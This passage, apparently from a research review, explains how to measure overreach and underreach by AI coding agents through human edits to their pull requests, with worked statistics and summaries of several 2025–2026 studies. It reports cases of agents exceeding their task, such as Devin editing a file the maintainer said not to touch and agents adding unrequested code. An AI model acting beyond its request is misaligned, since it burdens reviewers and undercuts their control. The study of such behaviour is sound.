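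The audit also searched for the code in only one commit, but a review can span several. A reviewer might delete `clean_text` in one commit and add it to another file in the next, so checking only the first commit would misclassify the move as a deletion. Anyone who studies pull requests should repeat the audit on a sample of their own and search every file of the merged version for the missing code.

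## Combining edits across many pull requests

A study of an agent or a team may cover thousands of pull requests, and the researcher has to combine their labelled edits into a few figures. The method of combining them can affect the result as much as the edits themselves. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that much of the research on reviewing AI-written code uses the same dataset, AIDev, yet reports opposite results for change size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, repositories and thresholds each study uses.

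Most examples below use the deletion share, which is the fraction of agent-added lines that humans deleted.

### Lines, hunks and pull requests

Suppose an agent submits three pull requests. In one, it adds 1,000 lines and the reviewer deletes 500. In each of the other two, it adds 20 lines and the reviewer deletes none.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled deletion share | 500 ÷ 1,040 | 48.1% |
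| Mean share per pull request | (50% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 3 | 16.7% |
| Median share per pull request | Middle value of 0%, 0% and 50% | 0% |
| Pull requests with any deletion | 1 ÷ 3 | 33.3% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled share is the fraction of the agent's output that reviewers deleted, and the large pull request almost entirely determines it. The mean gives every pull request the same weight. It is usually the better main figure for overreach, because overreach is relative to a request and a pull request usually responds to one request. The 500 deleted lines don't affect the median.

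Real data can be just as lopsided. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked changes to code after it was merged. By the end of 2025, later commits had modified 23.6% of Devin's lines and 30.1% of human lines. When each pull request counted equally, the figures were 38.0% and 34.5%, so Devin's code looked less durable than human code instead of more. Devin's largest pull request, to a project called pdfme, explains much of this reversal. In a later reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues found that it contained 41.7% of Devin's lines and that only 4.8% of those lines had changed after the merge.

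Counting hunks is a compromise between counting lines and counting pull requests. Deleting a 100-line function is often a single decision, and this method counts it once. But the researcher must decide when a hunk counts as deleted. If the 1,000-line change consists of ten equal hunks and the reviewer deletes half of each, all ten count under an "any line" rule and none under a "whole hunk" rule. If each of the two small changes is one hunk, the deletion share is 10 ÷ 12 (83.3%) under the first rule and 0% under the second.

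An "any line" rule also gives higher figures for larger units. *Will It Survive?* used this rule and, with each pull request weighted equally, found that the modified share of human code was 34.5% for lines, 44.8% for hunks and 88.2% for files. The same code will therefore look much less stable in a study that counts files than in one that counts lines.

The same problem affects studies that only record whether a pull request needed any revision. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that a larger share of code updates required revisions after firms adopted AI agents. A single very long update can't dominate that share, but longer updates have more lines that might need correcting. If a reviewer had an independent 1% chance of deleting each line, 18% of 20-line updates would lose at least one line, compared with 87% of 200-line updates.

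Averages of addition shares (human additions divided by agent additions) need even more care, because these shares can exceed 100%. Suppose an agent adds 2 lines to one pull request and the reviewer adds 48, while nine other pull requests have 100 agent lines each and no human additions. The mean share is 240%, all of it from the smallest pull request, while the pooled share is 5.3%. Reporting the number of added lines per pull request alongside the share avoids this problem.

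### Which code to leave out

Researchers often exclude code that nobody wrote by hand:

- Generated files, such as the output of a build tool.
- Vendored code, which is third-party code that a project has copied into its own repository.
- Lock files, which record the exact versions of the libraries a project uses.

Such files can be very long, and one command can replace all their lines. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 lines could belong to a lock file. Excluding that file would lower the pooled deletion share from 48.1% to 0% if the reviewer had deleted those 500 lines, or raise it to 92.6% if the reviewer had kept them.

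In the reanalysis by Rahman and colleagues, including vendored and generated files made human code look much less durable than agent code. Later commits had modified 46.5% of human lines with these files included, but only 25.0% without them. The agent figures barely changed, because 96% of the 205,180 lines that the original path rules excluded came from human pull requests, mostly from one bundled file.

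The usual way to find these files is by path, with rules that exclude folders such as `vendor`, `node_modules` and `dist`. But the reanalysis found another 4,102 generated lines that the original path rules had missed, including lines in files with names that begin with `zz_generated`. Because exclusions can also hide a reviewer's deletion of unwanted generated files, it is best to report results with and without the exclusions.

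Path rules exclude whole files, so they can't remove formatting edits from files that belong in the study. Those edits need the separate treatment described earlier. Any exclusion must apply to both the numerator and the denominator of the deletion share. Leaving deleted lock-file lines out of the numerator but keeping the lock file in the denominator would make the share too low.

Some studies limit the number of lines they follow in each pull request to save time. This also gives the largest pull requests less weight, because most of the removed lines come from them. One of the designs that Rahman and colleagues tested followed at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file, which left out 57.1% of Devin's lines.

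### Pull requests with no edits

Many pull requests are merged without any visible human edits. Agents made every commit in 54.1% of the merged pull requests for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could identify the authors. When more than half of an agent's pull requests have no edits, its median deletion share is zero, however heavily reviewers edit the rest.

Reporting how often humans edit and how much they delete when they do is more informative than reporting only the overall mean. In the example, the reviewer deleted code from 33.3% of the pull requests, and the mean deletion share among those was 50%. Multiplying the two gives the overall mean of 16.7%. An agent whose reviewers deleted a sixth of every pull request would have the same mean but a different problem.

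The two measures can rank agents differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the average share of commits made by agents was 81.6% in Copilot's pull requests and 80.1% in Devin's. But 51.8% of Copilot's pull requests consisted entirely of agent commits, compared with 56.9% of Devin's.

A pull request may also have no edits because nobody examined it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Suppose two teams use the same agent, and reviewers on both teams delete an average of 10% of its code from the pull requests they review. If one team reviews 80% of its pull requests and the other reviews 40%, the average deletion across all pull requests will be 8% for the first team and 4% for the second. The agent would look twice as good on the second team only because that team reviewed a smaller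 share of its work. A study should therefore separate reviewed pull requests from unreviewed ones, though those approved without being read will still count as reviewed.

### Rejected pull requests

A rejected pull request has no merged version to compare with the agent's version, so the comparison leaves it out. Suppose two teams receive the same bloated change. One deletes 500 lines and merges the rest, while the other closes the pull request. Only the first team's data will contain a sign of overreach, although the second team may have thought less of the work.

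In the repositories that Rahman and colleagues selected for their original study, projects had merged 2,302 of 4,563 agent pull requests (50%) and 2,386 of 3,132 human ones (76%). Comparing only merged code therefore leaves out about half of the agents' pull requests but only about a quarter of the humans'.

Treating every rejection as a complete deletion would overstate deletions. Peralta and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear agent failures. A researcher can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible mean deletion share. With three rejected pull requests added, the agent in the example would have a mean of 8.3% if reviewers would have kept every line in them, and 58.3% if they would have deleted every line. The range is wide because the deletion share is unknown for half of the pull requests.

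Baumann and colleagues make a similar calculation for coding sessions whose logs are missing because the user abandoned the work. The average success score in their data, 73.2 out of 100, would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero.

A change in the projects and agents a dataset covers can also look like progress. Between the April and September 2026 releases of Baumann and colleagues' dataset, the share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. The agents may have improved, but the two overall percentages don't separate any improvement from the effect of the new mix of users and tools.

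### How far the choices can move a result

The best available test of such choices is the reanalysis that Rahman and colleagues published in November 2026. It follows code after the merge, so it offers only a methodological lesson for studies of reviewers' edits.

The researchers started with 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. They varied how they tracked lines, which files they included, whether they counted lines, hunks or pull requests, what counted as a modification, and whether they compared code across all repositories or only within each one. This produced 88 combinations, called specifications. Half covered Devin, and the other half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as a group.

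Each specification produced a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly later commits change agent code and human code. A ratio above 1 means agent code tends to change sooner. For example, if commits change 10 of every 1,000 still-unchanged human lines on a given day, a ratio of 1.5 means they change 15 of every 1,000 still-unchanged agent lines that day, and a ratio of 0.8 means they change 8.

In the comparison across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request counted once, and 1.56 when each hunk counted once. Removing just one pull request, the large one from pdfme, raised the first ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

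The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate and helps show whether such differences could be due to chance. It gets smaller with more independent observations, but lines in one repository aren't independent, because a single commit can change many of them. Reformatting 500 lines in one commit provides much less information than 500 separate decisions would. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating lines in the same group, such as a repository, as related.

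Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when the analysis treated lines as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when it clustered errors by repository. The first interval suggests that Devin's code lasts longer than human code, but the second is compatible with Devin's code changing at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the rate of human code.

The table shows what this did to the 22 specifications that compared Devin's code with human code across repositories.

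| Treatment of errors | Devin's code changed later | No clear difference | Devin's code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Even the three remaining "sooner" results may be due to chance. When the researchers randomly reassigned the agent and human labels among the pull requests, about 35% of the shuffles produced at least that many such results.

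Comparing code only within the same repositories removed all the clear differences between Devin's code and human code. This restriction matters because projects differ in how often they change code, and Devin works in only some of them. Over 30 days, for example, 51.7% of Devin's pull requests had code modified, against 46.0% of human ones, but the difference reversed in the 31 repositories that contained both. However, with so few repositories, the study could have detected only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so a substantial difference may still exist.

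The choices mattered less for the other four agents. With errors clustered by repository, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 specifications and changed sooner in only one. The researchers attribute this mostly to Copilot.

Edits by the same reviewer are also correlated. If a maintainer who dislikes logging deletes it from 50 pull requests, those deletions reflect one person's preference and are weak evidence of how other projects would treat the agent's work. A comparison of deletion shares should therefore cluster standard errors by repository and, where possible, compare agents within the same projects.

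### What a study should report

Summary figures alone aren't enough to reproduce a result. Nobody could work out the pooled share of 48.1% in the three-change example from the mean of 16.7%. The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per pull request, from which others can calculate either figure. At a minimum, a study should report:

1. The agents, repositories and dates it covers, and how many pull requests it collected, how many the projects merged or rejected, and how many it dropped at each step.
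2. The rules for choosing the agent and merged versions, and the tools and settings used to identify editors, moves and rewrites.
3. For each pull request, the repository, whether a human reviewed it, the number of lines the agent added and removed, and the number of lines in each category of human edit, including zeros.
4. The numerator and denominator of each deletion and addition share, and what happens when the denominator is zero.
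5. The exact exclusion rules, how many lines each one removed, and the results without them.
6. The pooled share, the mean per pull request, the percentage of pull requests with any edit, and the percentage of all agent lines that came from the largest pull request.
7. For comparisons between agents, how many repositories contain work by both, whether the comparison is within or across repositories, and how the study clustered its errors.

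## What studies of human edits have found

To test whether deletions are signs of overreach and additions are signs of underreach, a study would need to count the agent's lines that people deleted and the code that people added, then compare each edit with the original request. Four studies have done part of the counting, but they count different edits, and none compares the edits with the request.

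| Study | Edits it covers | Deleted lines | Added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | From the agent's first edit to the commit | The agent's lines only | Only as a share of the whole commit |
| Yamasaki and colleagues | The next human commit to a file | Lines of any origin | Not counted |
| Watanabe and colleagues | From the second commit to the merge | Lines of any origin | Lines by anyone, including the agent |
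| Cynthia and colleagues | Developers' commits after the agent's submission | Lines of any origin | Developers' lines |

### How much agent code people leave out

The September 2026 release of *SWE-chat* has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. All 589 developers had chosen to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire's own repository. The results therefore describe early adopters of one tool and may not apply to private company code.

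Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, and collaborative coding when it writes some of the code but less than 99%. The table shows what happened to the agents' lines in the sessions where the researchers could trace them. It leaves out sessions in which the human wrote all the committed code.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
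|---|---|---|---|
| They reached the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| A human overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| A human deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| *Code survival rate* | *65.4%* | *62.6%* | *69.9%* |

Developers deleted about eleven agent-written lines for every one they overwrote, so rewrites, which don't clearly indicate overreach or underreach, are rare in this dataset. But the deleted lines include any that the developer chose not to commit, and some may come from a failed attempt at exactly what the developer asked for. All of these edits happened before a commit, so the 29.8% is not an estimate of how much reviewers delete from a pull request.

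The lower deletion share in vibe coding could mean that the agents' code suited the task better or that developers checked it less. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. Vibe coding commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative coding. But users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both modes, after roughly 46% of their prompts.

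In the April release, which had a different mix of projects and tools, 44.3% of agents' lines had reached a commit. Vibe coding also became more common in the following months, but that can't explain the whole 15.1-point rise. In the September data, the share differs by 9.1 percentage points between collaborative and vibe coding, so even if every session had switched from collaborative to vibe coding, that would account for less than two-thirds of the rise.

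*SWE-chat* has no comparable figure for underreach. Agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the committed code and humans wrote the other 44.7%, but much of the human share isn't work that an agent failed to do. In 25% of sessions, the human wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code, debugging or running Git commands. If every session has equal weight in the average, those sessions account for more than half of the human share.

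The 119 files from documentation pull requests that Yamasaki and colleagues studied are grouped below by how many lines the human deleted after the agent's commit.

| Human deletions | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 34.5% |
| Some, but no more than the agent had added | 61 | 51.3% |
| More than the agent had added | 17 | 14.3% |

The paper's introduction says that developers accepted an average of 86.8% of the agents' line edits. That average covers only the first two rows and leaves out the 17 files with the heaviest deletions. If none of the agents' lines survived in those files, the average for all 119 would be 74.4%. It could be higher, because the researchers didn't check whose lines the human had deleted.

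Yamasaki and colleagues treat the 41 files without deletions as a sign that humans did little follow-up. But a commit that deletes no lines must add some, unless it only renames a file or changes its permissions. These 41 files may therefore contain additions, which the directional reading links to underreach and the study didn't count.

The 119 files are also a narrow sample. Only 3.7% of the files in the documentation pull requests had edits from both agents and humans, and the 119 exclude files that no human edited after the agent. Some of the human commits may have come after the merge, since the researchers set out to measure follow-up on changes that projects had already merged.

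### How often people revise a pull request

Watanabe and colleagues searched for pull requests containing the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" that developers opened between February 24 and April 30, 2025. Claude Code came out on February 24, so the results describe an early version and its first users. The researchers kept 567 pull requests, from 157 projects, that they could match with human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects.

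| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged ones with a single commit | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median number of later commits, where there were any | 2 | 2 |

Later commits appeared in 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests and 41.5% of the human ones. This gap isn't statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points lower for Claude Code to 10 points higher. The human group also covers a longer period, starting in April 2024, because there weren't enough matching pull requests from the same weeks.

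About two in five human pull requests also changed after the first commit, so a later commit alone is weak evidence that an agent misjudged the request.

Estimates of how often people edit an agent's work depend heavily on which commits count.

| Study | What counts as a revision | Share of merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A developer's commit after the agent's submission | 24.2% |
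| Watanabe and colleagues | Later commits, none of which names Claude | 26.5% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Any commit after the first | 45.1% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Any commit without an agent's mark | 45.9% |

The 26.5% comes from co-authorship data. Claude co-authored later commits in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests (41.1%) and was not named in any later commit in the other 126. Some of the 88 may also contain human commits. If the commits that don't name Claude were written by humans, the share of merged pull requests that a human revised by hand should be between 26.5% and 45.1%.

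The 24.2% is uncertain because Cynthia and colleagues give two different counts of the accepted pull requests that developers modified. The count in their results is 1,653 of 6,819, but the count in their description of the method is 4,339, which would be 63.6%. They don't explain the difference. Their headline figure, that developers accepted 74.1% without modification, is consistent with the lower count. The 74.1% is the average of the percentages for two groups of developers, and the figure for all the pull requests together is 75.8%.

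Many unedited pull requests may also have had no human reader. In the projects where they compared agents with humans, Duma and colleagues found recorded reviews on 71.08% of agents' pull requests. Only agents had reviewed 57.63% of those. About 30% of the agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded human review, although maintainers may have read others without commenting.

### What the revisions change

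Watanabe and colleagues read every later commit in the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests and labelled each commit by purpose to find out why the pull requests needed more work. Pull requests had about two labels on average.

| Purpose of the revision | Share of revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 27.1% |
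| Code style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |
| New features | 15.4% |
| Build settings | 14.0% |
| Automated checks and workflows | 7.0% |
| Performance | 1.4% |

The tests and new features are the clearest candidates for underreach, because they usually add something that was missing. They account for 35 to 68 pull requests, or 7% to 14% of those merged, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Whether the agent had left work undone depends on the request. In one case, an agent had written a basic feature for commenting on pull requests, and a later commit extended it to comments that span several lines. That is underreach if the user had asked for such comments, but a new request if the user thought of them only after seeing the first version.

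None of the labels identifies overreach. If a reviewer deleted an unrequested function, the commit might count as refactoring or housekeeping, along with edits that removed nothing. Bug fixes, the largest group, can involve deletions or additions. One fix made a program stop when a file operation failed, instead of printing a warning and continuing. The agent had handled the failure, but not in the way the project needed.

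The labels describe revisions by humans and Claude together, since Claude co-authored 34.1% of the 873 later commits. They also required a lot of judgment: the two researchers who assigned them initially agreed on only 64.1%, and one of the two then resolved the differences. The researchers didn't label revisions to the human pull requests in the same way, so the study can't show whether agents' work needs more bug fixes or tests than people's work.

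Cynthia and colleagues applied the same kind of labels to 360 commits by developers. They compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth, with the rest, whom they call peripheral. Core developers most often restructured the agent's code or improved its documentation (38.5% together), while peripheral developers most often fixed bugs or restructured code (36.2% together). The sample excludes commits marked as an agent's, so it is better evidence of what people chose to change, but the labels still don't show whether a change added or removed code.

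### Added and deleted lines counted separately

Cynthia and colleagues also come closest to providing the counts needed to read deletions as signs of overreach and additions as signs of underreach. They report separate counts of the lines developers added and deleted after the agent submitted its code and before the code was accepted.

| Group | Accepted pull requests | Modified by a developer | Mean added lines | Mean deleted lines |
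|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral developers | 5,759 | 23.5% | 40.4% | 24.5% |
| Core developers | 1,060 | 28.3% | 55.4% | 38.2% |

The paper doesn't define what the last two columns are percentages of, so although developers appear to have added more than they deleted, this may not mean there was more underreach than overreach. Suppose an agent adds 100 lines and deletes 10, and a developer then adds 40 and deletes 5. As percentages of the agent's added lines, the developer's additions are 40% and the deletions 5%. Dividing the developer's deletions by the agent's deletions instead gives 50%, which makes deletions look like the larger correction.

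Even with a clear denominator, the totals would mix edits with opposite meanings, because the study didn't trace where the deleted lines came from or check whether the added lines restored removed code. The means also overstate the size of a typical edit. The median numbers of added and deleted lines were small in both groups, so a few large revisions must have raised the means. The difference between core and peripheral developers wasn't statistically significant.

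Three pull requests from the study show what such totals can contain.

| Project and agent's task | Lines the developer added | Lines the developer deleted | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| promptfoo: reprocess a model's unusable answers | 220 | 294 | Fixed type errors and logic, and added safety checks |
| polkadot-staking-dashboard: reorganise the project | 1,154 | 1,126 | Fixed type errors, style and imports, and reverted one of Copilot's commits |
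| PyNest: add a feature that controls access | 83 | Not reported | Added examples to the documentation |

In promptfoo, the developer was mainly repairing code whose tests had failed, and nothing in the description suggests that the agent had exceeded its task. Deletions still outnumber additions, so a raw count alone would suggest overreach. The dashboard developer's totals are nearly equal, as expected if most edits replaced one line with another.

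The reverted commit in the dashboard is the most likely example of overreach in the three cases, because the developer undid a whole piece of the agent's work. According to Cynthia and colleagues, the developer did so because the code "caused issues or was not needed". Unneeded code would probably be overreach, but a bug in code that the developer had requested would not. The total of 1,126 deleted lines does not separate the revert from the style fixes.

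Watanabe and colleagues also plot added and deleted lines separately and find no significant difference in either between Claude Code and human pull requests. However, these counts include Claude's own revisions.

### Corrections that these counts miss

Counting developers' commits in merged pull requests leaves out edits that reviewers ask the agent to make and all work on pull requests that never merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes one example of each. It covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects. It compares agents' and humans' pull requests by measures such as the number of commits and changed lines, but doesn't separate the agent's changes from the developer's.

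When Devin edited a file in a project called instructor, the maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next revision undid only part of the change, so the maintainer told it to "just revert the whole thing". The pull request was merged after Devin did so. This is a more direct sign of overreach than any of the totals above, because the reviewer objected to the agent touching the file at all. But it would not count as a developer modification in the study by Cynthia and colleagues if the maintainer never committed anything.

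The other example is a change by Codex to a project called Kiln. In a later commit, the developer wrote that Codex had done a decent job but "I had to fix a lot", especially in the user interface. The developer closed the pull request after about five weeks because the work was incomplete and still couldn't refresh login tokens. If the request called for a finished feature, this was underreach, and the developer had already spent time correcting Codex's work. A study of merged pull requests would leave out both the missing feature and the developer's fixes.

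Two cases are too few to show how common such corrections are, but other research suggests that reviewers often prefer explaining to editing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises a 2026 study by Khelifi and colleagues, which found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of those written by humans. When people did intervene in agents' pull requests, they mostly gave guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its context.

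Some corrections come only after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific change an agent had introduced. They found at least one within 30 days for 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests. The same agent had opened 69.6% of the fixes, and humans had opened 27.4%. The odds that a merged pull request would need such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans in the same projects and period. A reviewer who changes nothing may have missed a problem, but the researchers didn't sort these fixes by whether the agent had done too much or too little.

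### Whether anyone has sorted edits by direction

None of the studies described here checks people's pre-merge edits to an agent's code against the original request to classify whether each edit corrects too much or too little work.

*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) examines later pull requests that refer back to an agent's pull request and sorts them by the reason for the reference. The categories roughly separate changes that build on the agent's work from changes that undo it. Among references by humans, 48% were made to add new functionality or update existing logic, compared with 27% of those by agents. Reverts were much rarer, at about 11% for agents and a similar share for humans.

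These figures don't show that agents leave work undone far more often than they do too much. A later pull request that builds on an agent's feature may be the next planned task. A revert is stronger evidence that maintainers no longer wanted the change, although the reason could be a bug. The figures also leave out unwanted code that reviewers deleted before the merge, so they could understate overreach.

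Baumann and colleagues use a language model to sort users' messages to the agent into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and everything else. These labels don't separate overreach from underreach either. "You changed the wrong file" is one of their examples of a correction, and "you missed the check for empty addresses" would probably count as one too. The model's labels matched those of human experts for only 67 of 100 test messages, so even a finer set of labels would need checking by hand.

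Goel and colleagues test for excess by checking whether each piece of an agent's patch is necessary, but they don't use human edits. Part of the data for a direct test already exists in *SWE-chat*, which has the developers' prompts and a record of which agent lines reached the commit. A researcher could judge whether the prompts had called for a sample of the deleted lines, but would also have to judge a sample of the surviving lines for comparison.

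## Why the same edit can be read either way

Comparing edits with requests takes judgment, and people with the same evidence can disagree. Tang and colleagues had two people independently label the causes of 100 misalignment episodes, in which developers had objected to something an agent did. The two labelers chose the same causes in only 65% of the episodes, even though they had quotations from the conversations. A diff contains only code, and quite different events can produce the same diff.

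### Why a reviewer might delete code

Suppose the agent adds a line to `fetch` that saves each page in a cache (a store of earlier results), and the reviewer deletes that line.

```diff
 def fetch(url):
     reply = get(url, timeout=10)
-    cache[url] = reply.text
     return reply.text
```

The reviewer could have had any of these reasons.

| Reason | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
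|---|---|---|
| Unrequested | The user asked only for a timeout | Neither the request nor the project's rules mention caching, and nothing else in the request depends on it |
| Wrong | The user asked for caching, but the line also saves error pages | A test that fails on the agent version, or a review comment about the bug |
| Postponed | The user asked for caching, but the reviewer wants to release the timeout first | A later pull request with the same line |
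| Duplicate | The user asked for caching, but `get` already does it | Code in the base version that does the same job |
| Style | The user asked for caching, but the reviewer dislikes functions that change global variables | A style rule, or caching code elsewhere in the merged version |

Only the unrequested line is overreach. The duplicate comes closest, since the project didn't need it, but the agent was still trying to do what the user had asked. The remedy also differs, because an agent that duplicates code should search the project more carefully before writing, and telling it to do less might not help.

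Wrong code may be a more common problem than unrequested code. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues analysed, 17.82% involved a faulty implementation and 10.20% involved overreach. These are shares of complaints, though, and developers can often fix faulty code without deleting much of it. Developers took over from the agent in 13.33% of overreach episodes with a visible resolution, compared with 5.52% of all episodes with one, perhaps because undoing extra work is easier than describing what to undo.

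Agents often combine tasks in one pull request, which gives reviewers a reason to postpone some of the code. Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the Claude Code pull requests they classified, against 12.2% of the human ones. One developer closed a large pull request in favour of "smaller, more focused PRs". A reviewer could also delete half of such a change and ask for it again later. If the user requested both halves, the deletion is not evidence of overreach. If the agent added the deleted half on its own initiative, the deletion does correct overreach, even if the project later accepts that code. Telling these cases apart requires checking the original request, because the code can reappear in a later pull request in either case.

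An agent can also duplicate its own code. In a case described by Watanabe and colleagues, a reviewer found similar start-up code at several entry points and moved the common parts into a shared module. The program needed that code, but a measure based on line counts could classify the deleted copies as overreach. Another project closed an agent's pull request because the project's existing themes could achieve the same result more simply.

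A reviewer's comment is often the best evidence of why they made an edit, but it may give only one of several reasons. If nobody asked for the cache and it also saved error pages, a reviewer might mention only the error pages. Reviewers often leave no comment. In the same study, 64.1% of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests had no explanation.

### Why a reviewer might add code

Additions are just as ambiguous. Here the reviewer adds the check for empty addresses.

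```diff
 def fetch(url):
+    if not url:
+        raise ValueError("empty address")
     reply = get(url, timeout=10)
     return reply.text
```

| Reason | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The user asked the agent to reject empty addresses | The text of the request when the agent started |
| Vague request | The user asked for a "more robust" `fetch` | People who read only the request disagree about whether it includes the check |
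| Growing request | The user asked for a timeout, then mentioned empty addresses the next day | The times of the comments and of the agent's work |
| Extra wishes | Nobody asked for the check, but the reviewer likes to have one | The same reviewer adds similar checks to other people's code |

The omission is clear underreach, but failing to meet a requirement added to the request afterward isn't, at least in the agent's first submission. An agent such as Copilot, which doesn't see later comments on the issue, couldn't have known about it. If someone repeats the requirement in the pull request and the agent ignores it, that is underreach.

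Edits are harder to classify when the request was vague. Tang and colleagues attribute 15.36% of all episodes to underspecified instructions. Among episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted, the share is 44.10%. In one example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning buttons for moving between pages, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. If the developer then added the buttons by hand, they would look like something the agent had left out, even though the agent had built a complete feature of the wrong kind.

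The agent arguably should have asked, but not asking isn't always a mistake, because asking about every unstated detail would waste the user's time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al.) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

A practical test is to ask several readers who haven't seen the reviewer's edit what the original request calls for. Anyone who has already seen the check for empty addresses may think the request obviously implied it. If the readers disagree, the edit should go in a separate category for unclear requests instead of counting as underreach.

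### A feature that grew during review

The pull request mentioned earlier, in which a basic commenting feature gained support for multi-line comments, is number 118 in github-mcp-server, a program that lets AI models work with GitHub. Its history shows how much it matters what was asked for.

*Add line parameter support to create_pull_request_review tool* (ashwin-ant, 2025) is a submitted change generated with Claude Code. The existing tool could attach a review comment to code only through the `position` parameter. The change let users supply `line` instead and closed an issue about the tool's lack of support for inline comments with a `line` parameter.

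A maintainer replied that the project should probably also use `side`, `start_line` and a matching parameter for the starting side, to allow multi-line comments. The maintainer said it would be "awesome" if the contributor added them to the same pull request, and otherwise offered to try to add them the following week. The contributor then added the new parameters, checks on how users could combine them, and more tests.

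Watanabe and colleagues give this revision as an example of agents providing core functions but missing advanced features that developers need. The omission would be underreach if the request had implied multi-line comments. New scope is the better explanation, because the issue's title mentions only `line` and the maintainer treated the rest as optional for this pull request. The request could still be read as implying the extra parameters, since they belong with `line` and a thorough programmer might have added them all.

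The commit history alone would suggest that the agent had forgotten half the task, because it shows a basic feature followed by a larger one. Claude co-authored the revision, so a count of only the code that people typed themselves would omit it, while a count that included delegated edits would record it as underreach.

Users sometimes change the goal itself partway through a session. Baumann and colleagues, who sorted sessions by how the user behaved, call these users "mind changers". They distinguish them from "expert nitpickers", who correct how the agent carries out a stable goal, and "vague requesters", who leave most decisions to the agent. Mind changers appeared in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others.

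In one of these sessions, the user first wanted to hide a command in a command-line program and later decided to remove it. Suppose the agent had added a line to hide the command, and the user then deleted both that line and the command's old code by hand. If the edits were classified by line origin, the agent's deleted line would count as one sign of overreach and the deleted old code as several signs of underreach, even though the agent had done exactly what the user first asked.

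The percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the labels and matched human experts on only 69 of 100 test sessions. They may also miss many smaller changes of mind, since each session received one label for its dominant pattern. A user who mostly corrected details but reversed one decision would probably count as an expert nitpicker.

### One replacement, two mistakes

Sometimes an edit supports both readings because the agent made both mistakes. Suppose a user asks an agent to make `fetch` retry failed downloads. The agent writes a 60-line framework with a choice of waiting schedules and a way for other programs to add their own rules. It retries when the connection fails, but not when a site replies that it is temporarily busy. The reviewer replaces the framework with these 15 lines:

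```python
RETRY_STATUSES = {429, 503}

def get_with_retry(url):
    """Try up to three times if the site is down or busy."""
    for attempt in range(3):
        last_try = attempt == 2
        try:
            reply = get(url, timeout=10)
            if last_try or reply.status not in RETRY_STATUSES:
                return reply
        except ConnectionError:
            if last_try:
                raise
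        sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

A busy site sends back the code 429 or 503. Handling these codes corrects underreach, since someone who asks for retries would presumably want one when a site is busy. Removing the waiting schedules and custom rules corrects overreach, because the user asked for neither.

A raw count gives 60 lines of overreach and 15 of underreach. Both numbers are too high because much of the framework did what the user wanted, and most of the new code does the same thing. Recording the edit as one rewrite from 60 lines to 15, as recommended for replaced code, avoids the double counting but leaves out both the overreach and the underreach.

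To find the omission and the additions, a researcher has to compare what the two versions do. Sending a busy reply to the agent version would show that it doesn't retry. Checking each of the framework's features against the request would identify the two that nobody asked for. Recording one omission and two unrequested additions would be more useful than recording either line count.

### How often a deletion means overreach

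Bayes' rule shows how much these other explanations matter. It gives the probability that a deleted hunk was overreach, based on how common overreach is, how often reviewers delete it, and how often they delete code that was within the request.

Suppose that 20% of an agent's hunks are overreach and reviewers delete half of those. They also delete 15% of the in-scope hunks, because of bugs, duplication, style or anything else. For 1,000 hunks, this gives:

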